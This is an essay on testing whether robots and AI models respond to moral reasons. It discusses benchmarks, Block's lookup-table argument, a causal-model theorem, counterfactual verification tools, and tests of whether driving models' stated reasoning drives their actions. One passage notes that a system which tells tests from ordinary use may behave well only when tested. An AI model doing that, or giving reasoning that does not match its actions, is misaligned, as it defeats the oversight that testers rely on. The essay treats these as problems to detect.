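Asking a model to explain its decision is not an adequate substitute for varying the case, because the explanation can depend on when the model is asked for it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The models appealed more to duties and fairness when they reasoned before deciding, and more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, when they decided first and explained afterwards.

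Haas and colleagues also recognise that moral norms differ between cultures, and suggest that developing tests for different cultures may require global collaboration. A pavement robot might need separate lists of expected responses for cities with different customs about who gives way to whom, but every list should rule out running people over.

### Scenes with robots in them

A few tests use pictures or put the model in the position of a robot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents the ASIMOV benchmark, which starts with images from robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model suggests a way to make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the edit. The first model then writes several situations and instructions for the new image. The benchmark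 tests whether another model can identify which instructions are undesirable.

The written situation can change the right answer while the picture stays the same. An instruction to pick up a chainsaw and cut off a table leg might be reasonable for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. The best-performing model, which had received a written set of rules, or "constitution", matched the preferred answers 84.3% of the time across the whole benchmark.

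That percentage does not measure how often adding the child changed the answer. Many of the automatically written instructions, such as one to swing a chainsaw around, can also be recognised as bad without the image. The researchers therefore made a smaller set by hand, with 59 images or situations and 159 instructions. In one item, the model has to judge whether to place a sheet of paper or a finger under the object in the picture. To test whether a model responds to the child, a tester could give it the same instruction with the original image, with the child added, and with a harmless object such as a chair in her place.

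*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pictures affect moral judgement. Six models received the same dilemmas as text, as their own written description of an image, or as the image, which also contained the text of the dilemma. In one experiment, only the ratio of lives saved to lives lost varied, from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, the probability that LLaMA-3.2-90B would act rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the ratio improved. With images, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. Most of the models responded to the numbers in text, and several became less sensitive to them when they received the image.

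The models could copy out the text in the image almost perfectly, so a failure to read it does not fully explain this result. Their written descriptions of the images also led to much the same choices as the original text. A planner that passes a text test may therefore respond differently when it gets the same facts through a camera. However, these pictures looked like computer game scenes, and the models are no longer the latest. The larger of two Qwen models was also more consistent than the smaller one, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

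*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models make choices as androids in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Nine of them behaved significantly differently in the full scenes than in a text-only version. The full scenes added pictures, dialogue and a memory of earlier events, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

The researchers also wrote three dilemmas about sacrificing an android to help humans. GPT-4.1 always chose to save a human, or information that could save a human, over an android. But when it had to kill an android to get such information, it did so only 5.1% of the time. Li and colleagues see this kind of change as a sign that the models' moral reasoning is unprincipled. Yet many people think there is an important moral difference between killing someone and failing to save them. If androids matter morally at all, GPT-4.1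 may have been responding to that difference. Before calling the change inconsistent, a tester would have to decide whether the edit to the dilemma had added a reason to choose differently.

In all these tests, the model only has to choose or judge. *MoralityGym* (2026) comes closer to physical action by having a simulated robot move around a grid with people, trolleys and levers. It has 98 scenarios, and researchers can change who is on the tracks, how many there are and where they stand.

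Google has also tested Gemini Robotics ER 2 on a humanoid robot. Hansen and Xu report that the model stopped the robot when a person was nearby and let it continue only once the area was clear. The test covers both the appearance and the removal of a reason, so a robot that simply stayed still would fail. The next test could be to roll an empty trolley past the robot, to see whether it stops for people or for anything that moves.

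## What input-output behaviour cannot show

Suppose the parcel robot passed every input-output test that anyone ran. It stopped for people on foot and in wheelchairs, ignored red coats, and kept its distance from slow walkers. Several philosophers have argued that such a robot might still not respond to reasons, because its outputs could come from the wrong kind of process.

### A machine that looks everything up

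In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary machine that would pass even though it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers first writes down every hour-long typed conversation in which one side always makes sense. The list is enormous but finite, because there is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine always answers sensibly, but the programmers did all the thinking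 in advance.

Block compares this to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but the games aren't evidence of his own intelligence.

The same trick would in principle work for a robot. Block imagines eyes that, like a film camera, deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of possible series in a given time is also finite. Programmers could therefore write down a suitable movement for each series.

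Such a table would meet even the strong standard of reasons-responsiveness if we define that standard by inputs and outputs. Let h be the history of everything the robot has sensed. The programmers make sure that, for every h, the table's output f(h) is in the set of acceptable outputs E(h). The robot would stop for the woman and give way to every wheelchair user without ever weighing anyone's safety against a late parcel.

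Block claims that some processes, such as looking up stored answers, do not count as intelligent however good the behaviour is. He does not conclude that machines cannot think, or that all intelligent behaviour must come from the same kind of process. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent on discovering that their minds worked quite differently from ours.

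### How large the table would be

Suppose we again describe the parcel robot's situation by 20 yes-or-no features, and the robot updates them ten times a second. One second then contains ten time steps, and the number of possible histories is

(2²⁰)¹⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

If the table used a single atom to store each answer, it would need the atoms of more than a thousand suns.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) uses this kind of arithmetic to reply to Block. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that no such machine could exist in our universe if the test lasted a minute or more.

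He first argues from a sample of answers to a general ability. A machine that stored answers only to the questions in the test could be quite small. But if the judge picks 100 questions at random, a machine that can answer fewer than half of all possible questions has less than a 1 in 500 chance of answering more than three-quarters of the sample. A good result is therefore strong evidence that the machine can also answer questions outside the sample.

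Shieber then works out how much storage that ability would require. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. He estimates that English carries about five bits per word and that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. This limit is deliberately generous, since it allows one bit in every region of the smallest physically distinguishable size. Even so, a machine that relied on stored conversations would run out of room after about 140 words.

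Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also considers the time needed to fetch an answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine the size of the universe would take billions of years to reach its most distant entries. Once he requires answers to arrive during the test, the longest conversation the machine could sustain is about 27 seconds.

The parcel robot's table for one second is far below Shieber's limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits. It is also below two stricter limits he mentions. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated one from the number of quantum states in the universe. The other follows from work on gravity, according to which a region's surface area limits the information it can contain. But every extra time step multiplies the number of histories by about a million, so the table soon exceeds all three limits.

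| Limit on the universe's storage | Bits | Time steps at which the table exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's estimate, leaving out gravity | 10⁹⁰ | 15 |
| Limit based on surface area | 10¹²⁰ | 20 |
| One bit in each smallest region | 10²⁰⁰ | 34 |

At ten time steps a second, the table would outgrow even the most generous limit within three and a half seconds.

The need for a quick answer sets an even stricter limit. If the robot acts ten times a second, a signal has a tenth of a second to reach the right entry and return, so no entry can be more than about 15,000 km away. Shieber uses a terabit per cubic centimetre as a more reasonable storage density. A ball of that radius, more than twice as wide as the Earth, would then hold about 10⁴⁰ bits, enough for six time steps but not seven.

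However, the table would not need most of its entries. In a typical one of the 2²⁰⁰ histories, people and vans appear and vanish at random several times a second. Suppose we keep only the histories with at most three changes in the whole second. The robot can start in any of 2²⁰ situations, and each of the 20 features can change at any of nine moments, which gives 180 possible changes. The number of histories with none, one, two or three of these changes is

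2²⁰ × (1 + 180 + 16,110 + 955,860) ≈ 1.02 × 10¹².

If every answer is either "stop" or "drive on", this table takes up about 127 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card. It would have no answer for any second in which more happens, but a tester who staged only simple scenes would not discover this gap.

This table is small only because we have already reduced the street to 20 features. A raw black and white image of 26 by 26 dots has 2⁶⁷⁶ possible versions, more than 10²⁰⁰, so the robot cannot recognise people and vans by looking up images in a complete table. Something else must recognise them before the robot can use the table of features. A robot that used a trained network for recognition and a table for choosing actions would be a fairly ordinary machine. It is much less obvious that such a robot fails to respond to reasons, because recognition is the difficult part and the network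 would do it before the table was used.

### What is left of Block's point

Block anticipated the objection about the table's size. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, even if it is physically impossible. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the table could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that the limit based on surface area holds whether or not matter is infinitely divisible. This answers the suggestion that the table could fit inside a head, but not the point about definitions, which Shieber accepts.

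Block's machine is still a good reason not to define reasons-responsiveness by inputs and outputs alone. Fischer and Ravizza's definition avoids the problem because it requires the agent to recognise the reason. The tracking condition for meaningful human control may not exclude the machine, but that seems acceptable for a theory about human control, since the robot would be doing what its programmers wanted.

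Shieber's reply is convincing if the tester wants evidence rather than a definition. A robot that copes with long and varied encounters, chosen at random, is not looking up its answers in a complete table, but it could still have memorised part of what it does. Block thought that a machine with some stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people in a Turing test. He took the tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you told it that your father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

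Robot arms do something similar when they reach for the place where an object stood during training. Testers should keep the test scenes secret and draw new ones each time, because if the same 400 published scenes were reused, a robot could pass with 400 stored answers.

Another of Block's examples is a robot whose computer contains a complete description of your psychological mechanisms. The computer works out what you would do in each situation, and the robot does it. Shieber's calculation does not apply here, because the computer stores a theory instead of a list of answers and so need not grow exponentially as the test gets longer. Block suggested that this robot would simulate your thinking without thinking itself. According to Shieber, Block later said that this went too far. The suggestion is certainly harder to accept than his verdict on the lookup table, because the computer would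 have to follow each step of your reasoning to reach the right answer.

### Acting for the right reasons

A robot that works out its answers may still base them on the wrong facts. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that there would be something wrong with autonomous weapons even if they never made a mistake. They imagine a racist who wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins the army when his country goes to war against them for a just cause. Even if he kills only people whom a soldier is allowed to kill, we would still object to sending him, because of his motive. An autonomous weapon doesn't share his hatred, but they object that it could not act for the right reasons either, because it cannot act for reasons at all.

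A racist soldier would probably behave differently if ordered to protect the people he hates, so a test scene with those orders might expose him. But no test scene could refute the claim that a weapon has no reasons of its own, because that claim is not about what the weapon would do.

A similar dispute concerns the moral Turing test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed in 2000. The test restricts the conversation to moral questions, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person. It is appealing partly because people who disagree about ethics could use it without first agreeing on a theory. Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a version in which the judge compares the actions of a person and a machine and says which acted less morally.

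In 2016, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against the moral Turing test because it rests on imitation. A machine might pass by deceiving the judge, or by reaching good answers through poor reasoning. It might also do no better than a person when it could do better. They prefer to verify the design, which means building the robot so that people can inspect its reasoning and use it to predict how the robot will act.

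A test of reasons-responsiveness avoids the problem with imitation because the robot does not have to resemble anybody. The tester can also set a standard that most people would not meet. But the objection about poor reasoning still applies, since the tester sees only the output.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, agrees that conforming to a norm is not enough for responsibility. It isn't necessary either, because we often hold people responsible for breaking a norm. But Fleig-Goldstein thinks a richer behavioural test could help. The tester changes the system's own limitations and checks whether the system adapts its strategy so that it still does as well as those limitations allow.

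A tester could halve the computing time the parcel robot has for each image. A robot with a suitable strategy would slow down, because it would need longer to detect people. One that had merely learned to drive at a certain speed on certain streets might not slow down. This change arguably breaks the rule that the mechanism must stay fixed, so the tester would have to state in advance that computing time counts as part of the situation. This would still be an input-output test, so it would rule out some kinds of poor reasoning but could not confirm that the robot's reasoning was good.

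### When two reasons never come apart

A tester can often find out which of two candidate reasons a robot responds to, such as people or dropped kerbs, by running more scenarios. The tester needs a scenario in which the mechanism operates and only one of the two reasons is present.

Other candidate rules will remain, though. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million scenes, and a rule for the robot has to specify "stop" or "drive on" for each. After a tester has tried 1,000 scenes, more than 2^1,000,000 rules still fit all the results. Most of these are absurd, such as one that stops for people only in the scenes the tester happened to try. We dismiss them because we expect a robot to follow a fairly simple pattern. That expectation is reasonable, but it is an assumption about the mechanism that the outputs alone do not justify.

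Sometimes no scenario can separate two reasons. Suppose one robot stops because driving on would injure the woman, and another because driving on would break a moral rule against injuring people. The rule forbids driving on exactly when somebody would be injured, so A(x′) = B(x′) in every scenario. If this were only a company rule, the tester could suppose that the company had abolished it and give the robots new instructions, but nobody can abolish a moral rule. Many people would still think better of someone who stopped out of concern for the woman than of someone who cared only about obeying the rule.

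Another test one might try is whether each robot would help the woman if she tripped over by herself. This might work for people, since someone concerned about her will usually care about more than whether they injure her. It is less likely to work for a parcel robot, which may have no way of helping.

A city that licenses the robots can ignore the difference, because people on the pavement are equally safe with either robot. It matters only for judging the robots themselves. Reasons that coincide throughout a test but not on the street are far more dangerous. A system that can tell a test from ordinary use may also behave well only in tests, so testers should compare its test results with records from ordinary use.

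### Whether it matters what would have happened

Carolina Sartorio's challenge would remain even if we knew what a robot would do in every scenario. In her example, Frank would have spared his enemy for the sake of the man's children, if there had been any, but Insensitive Frank would not. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* sets out her argument from this pair of cases.

Frankfurt's example led Fischer and Ravizza to hold that responsibility depends on how an action actually came about. If that is right, the two men can differ in responsibility only if their actions came about differently. Yet both seem to have fired because of the same desire for revenge. Frank had an ability that the other man lacked, but he did not use it, and an unused ability does not seem to explain anything. When a fragile glass falls and doesn't break, we would hardly mention its fragility to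 explain why it is intact.

Sartorio solves this by treating absences as causes. Frank fired partly because no children depended on his enemy. No children depended on Insensitive Frank's enemy either, but their absence did not cause his shot, because he would have fired even if some had. On this view, sensitivity to reasons is a fact about what actually caused the action.

Jingbo Hu thinks that this solution counts too many things as causes. You might stay at home at the weekend because there are no interesting films on, but it is also true that no violent intruders have driven you out of the house. It is hard to find a principle that counts the first absence as a cause but not the second. Hu also argues that Sartorio's challenge affects almost everyone who explains responsibility in terms of responsiveness to reasons, including people who reject Frankfurt's example. If we hold people responsible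 when their motives explain what they did, a feature that explains nothing about the action should not affect our judgement.

Hu's own reply uses David Lewis's view that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history. Frank believed that his enemy should die, but would have given up this belief in light of new evidence. Insensitive Frank's belief had the same content, but no evidence would have changed it. Functionalists hold that beliefs are defined partly by how they interact with evidence and other mental states. On that view, the two men had different kinds of belief, and these beliefs were among the causes of the shootings. So when we learn that Frank was responsive to reasons, we learn something about what caused him to fire.

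This reply does not make Black relevant again in Frankfurt's example, since his plan to intervene is not evidence about the mental states that led Jones to shoot. The reply does depend on functionalism, because someone who identifies beliefs only by their content could insist that both men acted on the same belief. It also implies that Insensitive Frank would probably not be responsible for the killing, because his fixed belief resembles a delusion. Hu accepts this surprising result.

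With robots we can often avoid the dispute about absences. When the parcel robot checked the empty pavement, its software computed the result "no person ahead", and this result helped cause the next movement. Sartorio and Hu could both count the result as part of what actually happened.

A tester who sees only a robot's inputs and outputs can't identify which parts of its program were running as confidently as one who can inspect the program. Suppose one robot checks every camera image for people, while another checks only when its microphone picks up footsteps or wheels. Both drive past a woman standing still and silent in a doorway, but only the first has checked for people. In a staged test where she walks into their path, both stop. The test shows that both robots can respond to her, but not which parts of their programs were running when they drove past the doorway.

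### What good performance can prove

Despite these limits, a good enough record of a robot's behaviour would prove that it had learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* for agents that do well under a sufficiently large set of changes to their environment. A causal model describes what would happen if somebody changed one thing, as well as which things tend to occur together. For instance, it would include how much more likely a pedestrian is to step out unseen if someone parks a van at the kerb.

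The theorem represents the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a utility function U gives a score to the outcome. A change σ might force a variable to take a certain value or shift its value, or it might be a random mixture of such changes. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible average. The theorem requires this to be no more than some amount δ after every change:

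E[U | best policy under σ] − E[U | agent's policy under σ] ≤ δ.

If δ is zero, we can recover the complete causal model of everything that affects the score from the agent's decisions alone. If δ is small but not zero, we can recover an approximate model. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may leave out some weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with a sufficiently accurate causal model can use it to find decisions with low regret.

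A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose that stopping costs the parcel robot 1 point and hitting somebody costs 10, so it should stop whenever the chance of a person in its path is above 10%. People step out only from behind a parked van, and if a van is there, they do so with probability a. The robot can't see whether there is a van, but the tester tells it that there will be one with probability q. It should therefore stop when

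q × a > 0.1.

The tester raises q step by step, and the robot begins to stop when q reaches 0.4. It is acting as if 0.4 × a = 0.1, or a = 25%. The tester has worked out, without looking at the program, how dangerous the robot treats vans as being.

Suppose a is actually 25%, but the robot starts to stop only when q reaches 0.5, as if a were 20%. Just before that point, it loses 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25 points on average by driving on, when it would have lost 1 by stopping, so its regret is 0.25. A robot whose regret always stayed below 0.25 would have to start stopping at a lower q, so its implied estimate of a would be higher than 20%. This is why a robot that performs well must have an accurate model. The full proof uses switching points like this one to work backwards from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

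The theorem does give testers a reason to vary the scenes. A program that recognises wolves by the snow around them will have high regret when the wolves are on grass. So will an arm that has learned to move down whenever it is asked for the red object, once that object is no longer below it. An agent that does well under all the changes, including those that break the usual correlations, can't be relying on shortcuts of this kind.

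### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the agent to do well under every mixture of changes to every variable in the environment, which no finite test could confirm. Regret is an average, so a mistake that occurs in one encounter out of 10,000 and loses 10 points adds only 0.001 to the robot's regret on ordinary mornings. A robot that missed wheelchair users would still fail the theorem's conditions, because one of the changes they cover puts every pedestrian in a wheelchair. A tester who samples only ordinary mornings has no guarantee of detecting that failure. Richens and Everitt expect that we could still recover part of the causal model from an agent that copes with fewer changes.

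The theorem also assumes that the agent receives a description of each change, whereas a real robot has to detect changes with its sensors. This is not a serious weakness, because coping with a change is harder without being told about it, so an agent that managed it must also have learned the causal model.

Another assumption is that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment on which its score depends. That is reasonable for a program that classifies photographs, but not for a robot, since a pedestrian may decide to cross because the robot has slowed down. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the result that allows for such effects. Their example is a robot that moves around an industrial plant, handles tools and transforms products.

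The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment. If stopping were always best, the robot could perform perfectly without knowing anything about vans. Even when its conditions are met, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of the scores but not their average.

Finally, we have to know what the agent is trying to achieve. In the van example, the estimate of 25% assumes that the robot counts a collision as a loss of 10 points. If it counts a collision as a loss of 20, it will stop when the risk is above 5%, and the same switch at q = 0.4 implies that a is only 12.5%. A robot that overestimates the danger of vans can therefore behave just like one that cares more about collisions. The tester could distinguish them by varying the known probability that a person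 is directly in the path and finding the level at which each robot begins to stop. But an accurate causal model does not make a robot careful, since a malicious car would need an equally good model to hit people reliably.

### Why Block's question stays open

The theorem applies to any process that produces good enough decisions, including a lookup table. Suppose the table had a good entry for every observation and every change that the tester might announce, with the changes listed in small enough steps. It would start to output "stop" when q reached 0.4, and the tester would recover the same estimate of 25%. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that we could use the policy to answer any question that we could answer with the model. This holds for both the table and a robot that reasons about vans.

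According to *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the paper's title is misleading because "world model" suggests a part of the agent that represents the world and that the agent consults when it makes decisions. The theorem shows only that an outsider can construct a model from the agent's behaviour. The outsider also chooses the variables. If we asked the same person or language model about salt intake and blood pressure, and then about diet and life expectancy, we would recover a different causal model each time. It would be strange if the agent had stored each of them in advance.

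Block says that his machine exhibits only the intelligence of its programmers, so he would accept that, in the usual case, whoever filled in the table must have understood the environment. But he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without anyone's understanding having produced the table.

Shieber's argument makes the theorem more useful for real robots. A complete table of answers for long encounters could not exist, so a robot that handled them well would have to compute its answers from something far smaller. If the robot's record also met the theorem's conditions, that smaller source would contain as much information as a causal model. The robot might use this information much as a person does when they see a parked van and think a child could be behind it, or it might reach the same decisions in a quite different way.

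## Examining the program and its internal steps

If a robot's program is small enough, a tester with access to the code can prove how it would respond in every scenario of a given kind, including those nobody has run. Testers can't yet do this for the largest trained networks, but they can change a network's internal steps as well as its inputs to find out which steps affect the robot's action.

### From a crash log to a set of equations

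Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid, which an investigator can use to query a program after an accident, much as a lawyer cross-examines a driver. Their main example is the junction crash described earlier, in which a self-driving car hits a car that was signalling a right turn but went straight on.

The car's log records what its program had registered when it released the brakes. Each entry becomes an equation, such as p = 1.376 for the other car's position along one axis of the map and s = right for its turn signal. Together the equations describe the actual situation.

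An investigator can replace an equation with a different one, such as p = 1.250, to get one new scenario, or relax it to a range, such as 1.0 ≤ p ≤ 1.5, to get a family of scenarios. soid leaves the original scenario out of the family, so that what the car actually did can't count as evidence of what it would have done otherwise.

Everything outside the program then stays fixed until the car makes its decision, so soid doesn't need a model of how other drivers behave. But this also means the answer covers only the car's next decision, not whether that decision would have led to a crash.

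### From code to logic

Symbolic execution runs the program with the letter p standing for any number in the range, rather than one particular number as in an ordinary run. When the code reaches a condition that some values meet and others don't, the run splits in two, and each branch keeps a record of the condition that led to it. The result is a list of paths through the code, each with its conditions and its output.

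Suppose the car followed this invented rule: move if the other car is signalling right, otherwise wait if it is in the junction (p from 1.0 to 1.5), otherwise move. Symbolic execution would find three paths:

- s = right, and the output is "move".
- s is not right, p is from 1.0 to 1.5, and the output is "wait".
- s is not right, p is outside that range, and the output is "move".

Joined by "or", these paths form a single logical formula, Π, that describes the program's decisions. soid passes it to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values of the variables make a formula true. ("SMT" stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", which means that the formula can include arithmetic as well as "and", "or" and "not".) If φ is the edited log and β is the behaviour in question, there are two kinds of query:

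- The car *might* have done β if some values satisfy φ, Π and β together.
- The car *would* have done β if no values satisfy φ and Π without also satisfying β.

Suppose the investigator tests the invented rule, keeping p at 1.376 and allowing any signal. The solver finds that the first car waits when the other car isn't signalling, so the first car might have waited. The solver also returns the values it found, which give the investigator a concrete scenario to examine. When a "would" claim is false, the values it returns are a counterexample.

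### Three cars that made the same move

Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car's decision model by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The reasonable car received a heavy penalty for crashing and a reward for speed. The impatient car received a reward only for speed. The pathological car received a large reward for crashes and a small one for moving.

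All three cars drove into the junction and crashed. An explanation in words might not distinguish the reasonable car from the pathological one, because for both, moving was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. The other car seemed to be turning off, so the pathological car had no crash to wait for. The answers to the two questions described earlier should distinguish all three. The first question is whether a different signal could have made the car wait. The second is whether the car would have waited to lure the other car into its path if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn. The answers should be yes and no for the reasonable car, no and no for the impatient car, and no and yes for the pathological car.

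The reasonable car waits if the other car seems to be coming straight across, but has no reason to wait if it arrives first. In *soid*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues point out that an emergency might justify even the impatient car's behaviour. The answers describe how the car decides, but people still have to judge whether its behaviour is justified.

The researchers also asked whether the program had decided to move, which rules out explanations such as a brake failure. The table gives average times on a workstation.

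| Scenarios covered | Paths through the code | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| The actual one | 1 | 4 seconds |
| Any of three signals from the other car | 3 | 8 seconds |
| The same, with a third car outside the junction | 3 | 16 to 17 seconds |
| Any of three signals, with the other car anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5 | 19 | 139 to 280 seconds |

When only the signal could vary, soid proved that the impatient and pathological cars would always have moved, and found a case in which the reasonable car would have waited. When the position could vary too, the impatient car still always moved, but the other two might have waited.

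This last query is broader than the second question, which specifies that the other car isn't signalling a turn. The reasonable car might wait in the larger family because that family includes the case already found, so its answers are yes and yes instead of yes and no. The three cars still have different pairs of answers, but an investigator would have to ask the narrower question to find out whether the reasonable car sets traps.

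If the program stores p as a 32-bit floating-point number, p has about 4.2 million possible values from 1.0 to 1.5, and the three signals bring the total to 12.6 million scenarios. A fast computer could run a small program that many times. But if a second position could vary over a similar range, there would be about 5 × 10¹³ scenarios, and running them all would take some 20 months at a million runs a second. A proof would need more computation too, but the amount depends on the number of paths and the difficulty of the formulas, not directly on the number of values. A successful proof also rules out any failure within the family, whereas 300 successful random trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

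### Bugs, logs and badly worded questions

soid analyses the whole program, so it can expose faults that a test of the decision model alone would miss. In a second example, a program calculates a person's body mass index (BMI) and passes it to a decision tree that estimates their risk of diabetes. The program expects kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches. Suppose someone weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall. Their BMI is about 36, but the program calculates 250/70² ≈ 0.05 and classes them as low risk. The tree is working correctly, but its input is wrong.

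Judson and colleagues asked whether any weight would have led to a high-risk result, and soid took four seconds to find one. But the question put no limit on the weight. A person of that height would have to weigh 147,000 pounds for the faulty calculation to reach a BMI of 30. An investigator who read only the "yes" might conclude that the program responds sensibly to weight. Limiting the question to weights that people actually have would expose the fault, but the investigator has to think of adding that limit.

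Program size also limits the method, since a program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions can have over a million paths. Judson and colleagues reduce the number of paths by asking about one moment and a few variables, but their range query still took up to 35 times as long as the query about the signal. soid requires a program that makes no random choices, and it does not yet support deep neural networks.

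The answers depend on the accuracy of both the log and the copy of the code. If the manufacturer supplied a different version of the program than the car was running, the proof would be about the wrong program. Even an accurate log records only what the software registered. In Tempe, Uber's log contained an unknown object and a bicycle, not a pedestrian. An investigator who changed the label to "pedestrian" could learn how the later steps would have responded, which is mainly a question of reactivity. To find out why the software never produced that label, the investigator would have to include the code that processed the sensor readings, and that code may well contain a neural network.

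### Proofs about small neural networks

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used a related method on four small networks, of 5,152 to 101,888 artificial neurons, that steer a simulated car. The networks controlled only the steering, at a constant 20 mph, so fog was an irrelevant change for them. Fog is normally a reason to slow down, but it doesn't move the lane.

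At each of many points along a road, the researchers took one image in clear weather and one in fog, and defined all the blends between them:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

They then used bound propagation, which passes the whole range of s through the network and calculates limits on the output of each layer. The calculated range of steering angles may be wider than the true one, but never narrower. If it lies within the tolerance, the network is safe for every blend. If it doesn't, the network may have failed or the limits may have been too loose. To tighten the limits, they split the range of s into 16 parts.

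The tolerance comes from the car's movement. At speed v, a steady steering error Δ lasting T seconds moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by about

v²T²Δ / 2L.

The car had 67 cm to spare on each side. With T set to 1.85 seconds, that margin allowed an average error of up to about 0.84 degrees.

On a simulated highway, the calculations matched the test drives in all six combinations of network and bad weather or light. The match is weaker evidence than it would be on a new road, because the researchers had used drives on the same highway to choose T. On a second road, the error of a network trained only in clear weather was at most 69% of the tolerance in full fog but slightly exceeded the tolerance when s was 0.41. In low sun, the error was 37% of the tolerance at full strength and 187% when s was 0.60. Checking only the clear and full-strength images would have missed both cases where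 the error exceeded the tolerance.

Ghalan and colleagues think these intermediate failures explain why the car left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. But those laps used full-strength conditions, in which the calculated error was within the tolerance, so the tolerance probably doesn't account for something that matters on this road. They have not yet driven the car in the intermediate conditions, and a blend of two images may look quite different from thin fog or a slightly higher sun.

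The networks trained in all the conditions had the opposite problem. On the second road, one of them stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed the proof. The proof allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to vary freely at each of 133 points. Even ten strengths per point would give 10¹³³ combinations, but the calculation took only a few minutes. The researchers found patterns that pushed the steering out of tolerance, though some of these may never occur on a real road.

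### Changing a driving model's stated reasons

Larger driving models often write a sentence of reasoning before they plan a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing". *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* changes this text while keeping the images the same, to test whether the text records the reason that led to the action.

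The researchers deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They also reworded each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of this irrelevant change from the effects of the other edits. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives average changes in metres, using 799 scenes for ORION and 349 recorded events for the other models.

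| Edit | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Cameras blanked out | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 | 2.41 |

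AutoVLA and ORION responded more to the presence of normal text than to its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the content, but the largest effect was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking out the cameras. Deleting the model's reasoning changed its planned path barely more than rewording it did. A false sentence could therefore mislead Alpamayo-1.5, even though the model usually planned much the same path without any sentence.

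Blanking out the cameras is a rather crude comparison, because it doesn't show how far the path should have moved. Nudging right instead of left might require a change of only a metre or so. Ignoring a false sentence may also be good driving. If the sentence is "The road is clear" but the camera shows a pedestrian, the model should follow the camera. The weak effect is evidence against using the text as an explanation, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model drives badly.

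The researchers also checked whether the models' unedited reasoning matched their paths. When AutoVLA's reasoning text included a direction, left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases in one set of scenes and 66 of 74 in the other. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 cases, about the rate expected by chance. Some of these mismatches may come from bends in the road, since a car that steers slightly right on a left-hand bend can still end up further left.

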